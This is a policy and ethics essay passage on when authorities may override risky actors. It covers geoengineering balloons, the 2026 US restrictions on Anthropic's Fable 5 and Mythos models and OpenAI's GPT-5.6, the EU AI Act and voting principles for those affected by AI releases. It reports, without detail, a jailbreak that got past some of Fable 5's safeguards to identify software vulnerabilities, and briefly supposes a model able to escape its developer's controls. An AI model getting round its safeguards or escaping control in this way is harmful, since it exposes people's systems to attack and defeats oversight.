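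*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already demands more when the possible harm is human extinction, and that states have a duty to regulate AI even though experts disagree about how likely it is to cause such a catastrophe. The paper bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. It acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if the paper is right, a duty to regulate falls on each state within its own jurisdiction and does not permit one state to use force against a developer in another.

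### Duties owed to every state

If a government lets its companies damage something that belongs to no country, states that have suffered no particular injury may want to object. The Commission addressed their position in another set of articles in 2001, on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts. Under Article 48, any state may hold another responsible for breaching a duty owed to the international community as a whole. The objecting state can demand an end to the breach and claim reparation on behalf of the victims.

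The law is much less clear about what such a state may do if the other ignores it. Article 54 preserves the uninjured state's right to take "lawful measures". These certainly include unfriendly but legal acts, such as ending voluntary aid, which resemble the hatchery's refusal to sell. The Commission deliberately left open whether an uninjured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts such as suspending a trade treaty, because it thought state practice was too sparse and inconsistent to settle the matter. In any case, countermeasures may not involve force.

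In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change that makes Article 48 more important. It stated that all states have a common interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas, so each state owes every other state a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The Court added that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies. It also judged risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, as Feinberg did.

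The opinion is not binding, and it concerned greenhouse gases. It gives uninjured states standing to complain about damage to the climate, but it does not authorise them to stop another country's power stations themselves. Thomson's passer-by goes straight from the driver's liability to firing the gun, but under international law a state that has a ground, and even standing, is still mostly limited to protest, litigation and the withdrawal of favours.

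### Balloons over Mexico and Nevada

Make Sunsets, an American company that Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded in 2022, deliberately releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, which can form particles in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight. It sells "cooling credits" to pay for the balloons. Biermann (2023) reports that the company claimed two flights in 2022 and planned at least three more for January 2023, each carrying 10 to 500 grams. The first launches took place in Baja California, Mexico. According to a Mexican government announcement, which appears in English in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023), the company did not monitor or recover the balloons, so it did not know what effect they had had.

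In that announcement of 13 January 2023, the environment ministry and the science council, Conacyt, promised to prohibit such experiments and, where necessary, stop them. Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023) cites the precautionary principle and an international moratorium. The moratorium is a non-binding decision that the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2010. It opposes geoengineering that might affect biodiversity but exempts small scientific studies. Agustín Avila's slides on the government's position, in *Geoingenieria Climatica*, state that no international agreement currently addresses geoengineering. They suggest using the precautionary principle to stop large-scale experiments, but these were not large-scale.

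Mexico's better argument was its authority over its own territory. ETC Group's *Mexico sets a global precautionary example by stopping solar geoengineering experiments* (2023) complained that the company had launched without permits and without the consent of the Indigenous peoples whose land it used. By April, Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023) also presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty. A government can turn away an uninvited visitor without proving any damage, just as a landowner can turn away a surveyor. De la Garza's *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (2023) reported that the company had stopped its Mexican launches until it could work with officials.

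The company went on launching from California and Nevada, where Mexico has no authority. On 15 April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company under the Clean Air Act and gave it 30 days to answer. In its press release, EPA (2025) reported over 124 launches and noted that the company wanted to expand significantly. EPA's *Information Request Questions* (2025) include how many employees the company has, how, where and when it launches its balloons, and whether it plans to change its procedure.

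A demand for information is the mildest kind of override, but it can still feel burdensome to a small company. Iseman called it "a little surprising and scary" for a two-person company whose main office was a motorhome, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*. As that title suggests, the EPA was relaxing its rules for much bigger polluters at the time. SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”* questions how and when the agency enforces its standards. The EPA's questions to the company were reasonable, but they would be easier to defend if the agency applied the same standard to every source of sulphur dioxide.

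The danger so far is negligible. According to EPA's *Government Action*, the company had reported releasing about 0.1 tons by May 2025. Elsewhere, EPA notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by roughly 0.3 °C for a couple of years. Even a million companies each releasing as much as this one would have released only 0.5% of what the volcano did.

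No federal law specifically covers solar geoengineering. Anyone who intends to modify the weather must report it at least ten days beforehand to a federal agency other than the EPA, but that agency only keeps track of the reports. The EPA began reviewing whether it had the power to stop the launches, especially if they grew significantly. In 2026 its head, Lee Zeldin, told reporters that the larger a release was, the more clearly it might violate the Clean Air Act, according to The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’*. Florida and Tennessee had already banned weather modification, and in February a congressman introduced a bill to ban it nationwide.

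Make Sunsets was still in business at the end of the year. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) found no publicly documented federal order shutting it down as of 2 December, though it warns against treating this as official approval. The company reported $527,318 in cash, enough for about 13 months, and gained 36 customers in November.

Zeldin's distinction by size is sensible. Halting a small release would be hard to justify on grounds of harm, because sulphur particles don't multiply as fish do and they fall out of the stratosphere within a few years. A large programme, however, could change rainfall in other countries, and stopping it suddenly could cause rapid warming. Congress could set an annual limit above which a company needs permission, and could count all companies' releases together, as Feinberg recommended for pollution.

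A limit set in Washington would still exclude most of the people who share the atmosphere from the decision. If the programme grew large enough to threaten significant harm, the Commission's articles would call for notifying and consulting the countries at risk. Others might also rely on what the Court said about the atmosphere in 2025, although it did not rule on geoengineering. Both arguments are weak at a scale of 0.1 tons.

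### The conditions together

The conditions below apply less strictly to milder overrides. The EPA needed only a plausible concern to ask its questions, while an order closing the company would need evidence of serious danger. Strength on one condition can sometimes make up for weakness on another. For example, a very grave and permanent loss can justify acting on a low probability. An unfair procedure is harder to make up for, because the people who want to intervene may be mistaken about all the other conditions. Joint owners don't need to show any danger, but they too need a lawful way to enforce their refusal.

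| Condition | What those who intervene must show or do | Earlier views that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Show that other people could suffer a serious loss | Mill and Feinberg on harm; Raz on losing a livelihood |
| Probability | Show that the loss is likely enough, given its size, on better evidence than one side's opinion | Feinberg's rules; Ripstein's common standard of care; Bostrom and colleagues on optimistic estimates |
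| Irreversibility | Show that nobody could repair the loss well enough afterwards | Sunstein on option value and irreparable loss |
| Necessity | Use the mildest lawful means that would work nearly as well | Thomson on self-defence; Mill on selling poison; Raz on the crudeness of coercion |
| Proportionality | Keep the cost of the override in line with the danger, with extra protection for bystanders | Thomson on stringent rights; Feinberg's weighing of harm against value; Nozick on what safety is worth |
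| Fair procedure | Hear the actor and those at risk, and apply the same rule to everyone | Maheshwari and Nyholm on domination; Hardin on mutual coercion; Ostrom on shared rule-making; Ripstein on equal independence |
| Compensation | Pay people whom the override puts at a special disadvantage, and pay for any excess | Nozick on the epileptic driver |
| Review | Let someone independent correct mistakes, and end the override when the danger ends or new evidence removes the reason for it | Maheshwari and Nyholm on unchecked power; Sunstein on waiting for knowledge |

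## How the US government intervened in AI releases in 2026

In 2026 the US government restricted access to new AI models three times, although Congress had passed no law on when officials may stop a release. Officials relied on persuasion and export controls, and decided for themselves how much evidence, notice and review to provide. Readers can judge those decisions against the conditions in the table above, though much of what officials knew is still secret.

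### Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, had a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding security holes in software, and considered it too dangerous for the public. According to an article on the legal-news site Mondaq, in April it let only the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies test the model, under Project Glasswing. When Anthropic wanted to widen access, the White House refused. No AI law required a developer to get permission to widen access, and the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to such a model. The refusal therefore seems to have depended on Anthropic choosing to comply.

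On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was for the public and had filters meant to prevent its use for hacking. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

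*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the requirement would last "until further notice", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

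The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, that let them use the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

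*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 24 June, before the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. The government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy.

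OpenAI released the model to government-approved partners on 26 June, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. In an announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, a developer, evidently OpenAI, called the limited launch a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restricted period lasted two weeks.

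The government asked OpenAI to wait but did not order it to. A competitor had just lost its newest models within hours of receiving a letter, and De Mooy thinks AI companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. If OpenAI would have launched more widely had it felt free to refuse, the request worked as an override. It was a fairly mild one because it delayed a new product rather than taking away one that customers already used.

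### The evidence against Fable 5

The government has not published its evidence, but it had reasonable grounds for concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, and Anthropic had acknowledged that someone would probably find a general way around them eventually. Officials who heard that researchers had already got past some of the safeguards could reasonably worry that a foreign intelligence service might get further.

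Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason for the controls. According to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, an anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It then tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are correct, blocking that ability in Fable 5 made almost no difference to attackers, because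 other models already offered it.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake, so its results need outside support, and they have some. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter backing the company by 14 June. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that the information Fable 5 provided was far more useful to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

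The comparison with other models suggests that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't fully answer the government's worry, because a more general jailbreak might have unlocked abilities that only Mythos 5 had. Anthropic, the government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for a general jailbreak without finding one. One could still have existed, but after that search, officials needed more than a narrow jailbreak to show that a general one was likely. On the public evidence, the possible harm was grave, but the government didn't show that it was probable enough to justify withdrawing the model.

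### Milder measures

Even if the danger was serious, the Commerce Department had milder options. It could have demanded Anthropic's test results, set a deadline for fixing the safeguards, or required Anthropic to route all security-related requests from Fable 5 to an older model. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, but that is a much smaller loss than having no model.

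The government could answer that Fable 5 would have remained exposed while Anthropic worked on the filter. This might have justified a pause of a few days with a fixed end date. But Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic could control, so officials could also have left it on while they gathered more evidence, then switched it off if they found something worse. The nine towns lose that option once the fish are in the lake. Waiting would still have carried some risk, because a hacker could have used the model to steal secrets or damage a power grid in the meantime, and switching it off wouldn't have undone that.

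The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick described. He feared military intelligence services in certain countries, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this use of the military-intelligence rule unprecedented. The requirement also applied to Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards and only trusted partners had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so Americans lost access to the models too, including people who used them to protect computer systems.

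### Notice, reasons and review

Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If that is true, Anthropic had good reason to think it had satisfied officials, and they owed it an explanation of what had changed.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the general danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no details of what made it urgent. At first, officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Without a written account, the company couldn't easily show that the officials were mistaken or know what would satisfy them.

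Anthropic could apply for licences, but only to the department that had imposed the controls. It negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued because it had employees in Canada who lost access. Legion LegalTech argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority.

There were good reasons to doubt that authority. People normally use an AI model over the internet without receiving a copy. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software in this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. A letter to Lutnick on 18 June, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration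 Regulations* (2026), said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls. Because the department withdrew the order, a judge may never rule on whether it was lawful.

An earlier dispute makes the lack of independent review more troubling. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. This doesn't prove that the June order was a punishment, and OpenAI's experience suggests that officials were more broadly concerned about cybersecurity. Still, a court or another independent body could have checked whether the order was based on evidence or was retaliation for the dispute.

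Programmable Mutter's *What the Anthropic fight says about AI regulation* reports that some commentators thought Anthropic was being hypocritical, since it had called for AI regulation and was now complaining about it. But the company supports a legal power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Supporting such a power is consistent with objecting to the enforcement of unpublished rules.

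### The Atlantic Council's criteria

The Atlantic Council analysis proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model that people already use, and that Congress then write them into law. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that could help measure how serious a flaw is. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability.

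The analysis also proposes dividing the work between agencies. CAISI would evaluate models, and the export-control bureau could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. In June the bureau could stop Fable 5 even though evaluating models is not its main job, while CAISI, which does evaluate them, had no such power. The analysis warns that developers might share less with CAISI if their disclosures could be used against them, so it proposes that the threshold for a review not depend on what they volunteer.

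To issue an emergency order, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would have to send the finding to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, which lasted 19 days. Requiring a written finding might have prevented the shutdown, because nobody has publicly identified any harm from the jailbreak.

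However, this standard looks too strict. If officials had to wait for ongoing harm, they could not act on strong evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster. A better rule would keep the proposed deadlines but let officials act on a serious and well-supported risk.

### What governs releases now

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 letter. It directed agencies to create a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or permit requirement. The National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models are covered.

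The Trump administration had finalised its AI framework by 3 August, but an official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported, or by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system. The framework exempts open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make the model work), according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that developers' own employees face limits on using a new model during the review.

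Even before the Fable 5 order, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the exact tests could help developers prepare for them, or help attackers. But De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could similarly publish the abilities that bring an AI model under review.

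On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

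*Who Can Say No?* argues that outside evaluators can warn about a release but cannot stop it, and this seems true of the accord's auditors. If an auditor found that a model could escape its developer's controls, the company would still decide whether to release it. But a warning can matter if it reaches someone with the power to act on it, such as a board or a government agency. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

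Congress may eventually pass its own law. One of the bills before it in August would require independent audits and security tests of the most advanced models. But in mid-November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) still described federal legislation as something the new Congress might pass, and noted that the president might veto it.

### The European alternative

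The EU has already written its powers into law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request anything from documents to a model's recall, and it can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must give the provider a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

The Act is less precise about the strongest measures. The Commission can demand steps to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The Act does not expressly require such an evaluation before a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Europe's main advantage is that a company knows in advance who may act against it and where it can challenge a penalty. But the Commission's process may also be too slow for an emergency that develops over a weekend.

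| Instrument | Effect on a release | Criteria | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Government access for up to 30 days beforehand, if the developer agrees | Secret | None made public |
| US export-control letter | Bars foreign nationals without a licence, which may force a full shutdown | None published for AI models | A lawsuit after the fact |
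| September accord | No power to stop a release | Voluntary commitments | Outside auditors, whom the companies hire |
| EU AI Act | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | In the Act, but partly vague | Court of Justice |

### Expression and unchecked power

*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns about what the government could do with powers like those it used in June. It argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers expression the Constitution protects. People use AI models to write and to look for information, so officials who can switch off a model for secret reasons could use that power against a company whose model gives answers they dislike. Even if officials never did so, developers might change their models to please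 them. This is again an objection to domination, but here the government holds the unchecked power.

It is unclear whether publishing a model counts as speech in American law. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing for encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech, but the court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing system for weights should include free speech protections whether or not weights count as speech.

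That seems sensible, because the usual protections would have improved the June order anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court required film censors to prove that a film was unprotected and to get a prompt decision from a judge. Similar rules for AI would still let the government stop a dangerous model, but would make it much harder to stop one based on a short letter and evidence that nobody outside the government could examine.

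### Once the weights are public

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because users never had copies of the model. If it had published the weights, anyone with powerful enough computers could have downloaded them and run the model without Anthropic's help. Anthropic could not have switched off those copies in response to Lutnick's letter.

Recalling a downloadable model would be almost useless even if nearly everyone complied. Suppose 5,000 people download a model on its first day, and the authorities persuade 99.9% of them to delete it. Any of the five people who still have it could post it online again. The developer can't reliably repair the model either. Anthropic added its new filter on its own systems, but people running a downloaded model can ignore an update, remove the filters or retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

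The government had a similar problem in 1979 with an article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*. A federal judge ordered the magazine not to print it. The government dropped the case six months later because a newspaper had published much the same information, so a court order could no longer keep it secret.

An effective override for an open model therefore has to come before publication, when there is the least evidence about how people will misuse it. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. A developer could also start with restricted access, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and publish the weights only after outsiders had tested the model, since it can't restrict access again once the weights are public.

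This makes the framework's reported exemption for open models hard to defend as a permanent rule. Its defenders can fairly say that open models are less capable than the best American ones, so reviewing them all would cost a lot and prevent little harm, but that is a reason to exempt weak models, whether or not they are open. If an open model became as capable as Mythos 5, the framework would exempt the model that most needed review before release.

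If a model is safe enough to publish, publishing its weights also protects users from arbitrary decisions by governments and the developer. After the Fable 5 order, Legion LegalTech's Canadian employees lost the model overnight, but they could have kept using it if they had had a copy on their own computers.

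## Who counts as affected by an AI developer's release decision

Legion LegalTech's Canadian employees had no say in the order that cut off their access to Fable 5, and they would have had none if Anthropic had withdrawn the model on its own initiative. The people whose computers a criminal might have attacked with Fable 5's help also had no say in whether Anthropic should release it. Many people would call this unfair because the decision affected both groups.

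The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea back to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The American political scientist Robert Dahl applied it to governments, but many later writers also apply it to companies, charities and even individuals. People affected by an AI release have a claim on the government that permits it under Dahl's version, and also on the developer under the wider one.

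### A group nobody can list in advance

In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out that who is affected by a vote can depend on its outcome. Suppose the ten towns are to vote on whether to clear the weeds with the fish or with machines. If they choose the fish, the river villages are at risk and ought to have had votes. If they choose machines, nothing changes downriver and the villages had no claim to vote. So nobody can say who is affected until the towns have decided, and the towns can't decide until somebody has settled who may vote. They could vote on that too, but somebody would first have to settle who votes on it.

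Who is affected by an AI developer's release decision depends on which option the developer chooses. Selling a model only to American hospitals would mainly affect the hospitals and their patients, while publishing its weights could affect anyone who uses a computer. If the developer held a meeting to choose between the two, it would have to decide whom to invite before knowing whom the choice would affect.

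Robert Goodin's solution, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), is to count everyone whom any option could affect, including options no one has proposed yet. The villages then get votes even if the towns choose machines. But the ten towns could decide almost anything. They could dam the river or pipe the lake's water to a distant city, so the people of that city would need votes too. According to Fung and Gray, Goodin concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

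This is less far-fetched for a powerful AI model than for a lake, because people on every continent run much the same software. But eight billion people can't consider each release. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, and argues that the principle then can't draw boundaries between groups, which is what its supporters wanted it for.

Others have tried to keep the group smaller. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends counting only the people a decision actually affects. The political theorist Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only essential interests in developing oneself and governing one's own life. His test would probably exclude a man who merely dislikes a chatbot's tone and include a patient who can't get treatment because of a cyberattack on her hospital.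 Under either proposal, nobody can list the group's members before a dangerous release, because nobody yet knows which patients, if any, will miss treatment.

Whelan thought that admitting the problem might moderate "the sometimes excessive claims" people make for democracy. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan overlooked the difference between democracy as an ideal and as a method of making decisions. A principle that is useless for drawing up a list of voters can still show afterwards that a vote left out people it should have included. Fung and Gray describe a similarly modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire. If a decision badly affects people who had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though the real wrong may turn out to be something else, such as a violation of their rights.

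### Subjection and stakes

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom a decision binds or coerces. It comes from an old argument that people should help make a state's laws because the state forces them to obey. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, distinguishes two versions. On one, you are subject to a decision if someone threatens you with sanctions to make you comply. On the other, it is enough that someone with effective authority commands you.

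A developer that releases a model commands very few people. Its terms of service bind its customers and its instructions bind its staff, but it has given no orders to the patient in the attacked hospital. Under the all-subjected principle, she therefore has no claim to a say in the release, though she does have one in her own country's laws about AI. The principle has the advantage of giving a definite list of voters, but it seems to miss her complaint, since losing her treatment may affect her life more than most laws do.

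The all-subjected principle isn't as restrictive as it looks, either. Valentini notes that both principles, taken seriously, would extend democracy beyond national borders to some degree. For example, a law that orders foreigners to stay out of a country commands people who had no vote on it.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, so equal votes are right only when the stakes are about equal. Dahl had considered proportional influence a troubling consequence of the all-affected principle, because it might give a greater say to people who pay more tax. Fung and Gray answer that ordinary institutions already work roughly this way. A school's parent-teacher association, for example, is normally open only to that school's parents and teachers.

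At a 2% chance of failure, each river household stands to lose 40 on average and each lake household to gain 9. Under the proportional rule, a river household would have about 4.4 times the voting power of a lake household. If everyone voted for their own interests, 2,250 river households would exactly balance the 10,000 around the lake, whereas with equal votes they would lose by more than four to one. The expected losses of those 2,250 households would also equal the lake households' expected gains, because adding up votes weighted by stakes is the same sum as adding up gains and losses.

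But the weights depend on the probability of failure, which the towns dispute. A town that puts it at 0.5% thinks a river household stands to lose only 10 and a lake household to gain nearly 40, so it would give each river household about a quarter of a lake household's vote. The towns would have to agree on the risk before they could count the votes, and that agreement would settle much of the dispute.

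Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the particular decision affects her. For AI, that would mean working out new voting weights for every release.

### One release, group by group

Suppose a developer has a model about as good at finding security holes as Mythos 5. It can sell the model today, with filters against misuse, or it can give it only to people who defend computer systems and wait three months before selling it to the public.

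Half a million customers would each gain 60 from getting the model three months sooner. Another 100 million people won't use it but depend on software it could help someone attack. Selling the model today gives each of them an added 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5,000, an average loss of 0.50. With equal votes, the exposed people would win by 200 to 1. Under the proportional rule, which weights each vote by the voter's average gain or loss, a customer would have 120 times as much say as an exposed person, but the exposed people would still win by 50 million to 30 million. If the added chance were only 1 in 20,000, the customers would win by 30 million to 25 million, even though about 5,000 people would, on average, lose 5,000 each.

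Customers need a vote less than any of the other people affected, because they already influence the developer by deciding whether to pay. Although the developer's terms bind them, most can go elsewhere. They can reasonably expect notice before the developer changes or retires a model they rely on, and compensation if the developer breaks a contract with them. Their interest in getting a new model sooner counts in the release decision, but it doesn't give them a right to the model.

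The people exposed to misuse pay the developer nothing, and most have never heard of the model. Notice would do them little good, since a patient can't do much with a warning that someone may attack her hospital. A vote wouldn't help her much either, because following the debate would take time worth more than the 0.50 she can expect to save by winning it. She needs someone whose job is to protect the 50 million that people like her stand to lose in total. A public authority with the power to delay the release could do that, and she should be able to claim compensation if she is harmed.

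In *Ethical Risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) ask whether each person connected with an AI system makes decisions about a risk, benefits from it, or is exposed to it. These roles can overlap. In their example of a self-driving taxi, a passenger shares the danger and gets a ride, while a pedestrian who never uses the service is only exposed to the danger. The company makes decisions that affect them both. People who can't make decisions about a risk depend on those who can, and so could be dominated by them.

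Douglas and colleagues argue that decision-makers are ethically responsible for the risks they impose, and that these responsibilities keep dependence from turning into domination. This seems too optimistic. The kind master in the republican example may also take his responsibilities seriously, but the man he owns is still at his mercy. Likewise, the patient remains at the developer's mercy unless somebody can hold the developer to its responsibilities.

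Withholding a model also affects people. The engineers who run a hospital's computers, for example, could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A complete ban would deny them that help while attackers kept using the tools they already had, but the three-month wait would give the engineers a head start. They would therefore oppose the ban and support the delay, so an authority would need to settle on its options before consulting them to learn which side they were on.

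Defenders can reasonably ask for early notice and a say in how the developer stages the release. More than their own convenience is at stake, because one volunteer who repairs a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. A hospital can be both a defender and a possible victim, so an authority that added up the members of each group would count some twice.

Workers are the hardest group for the proportional rule. A translator who could lose most of her income to a new model has a larger stake than almost anyone else, so the rule would give her a large share in the decision. But her loss would come from competition, like that of the failed examination candidates in Mill or the bakery in Ripstein. If a large stake were enough to justify a share in the decision, established bakers could vote to keep new bakeries out of town.

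The translator still has a claim to be heard, and a good case for public help with retraining or lost income if society gains from the model. A trade union may serve her better than a vote on the release, because her job depends more directly on whether her own employer uses the model than on whether a developer releases it. Fung and Gray observe that workers with a union are likely to have more influence over their employer's decisions on pay and conditions.

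Foreign nationals have all of these stakes and the fewest ways to protect them. Dahl recalled a Latin American friend who half seriously proposed that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to his country. Fung and Gray use an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere with a giant gun. Even if every American approved, people abroad whose weather got worse would have no democratic way to object, and in the novel one country sends soldiers.

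Giving every foreigner a vote in each American decision is not realistic, but military force is a poor substitute. Foreign governments could ask for notice and consultation, as the International Law Commission recommends for activities that may cause harm across borders. However, governments don't always represent the people at risk. One that hopes to use the model for espionage, for example, may want it released despite the danger to its people.

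### Businesses that build on a model

A business that builds a product on someone else's model is both a customer and a decision-maker, because it chooses what the model may do for its own customers. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) divides the final say between the provider, which develops the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use. Wang argues that providers should decide whether a model's abilities are too dangerous to release, since they usually see the danger first, and that deployers should decide on particular actions the model takes in their business.

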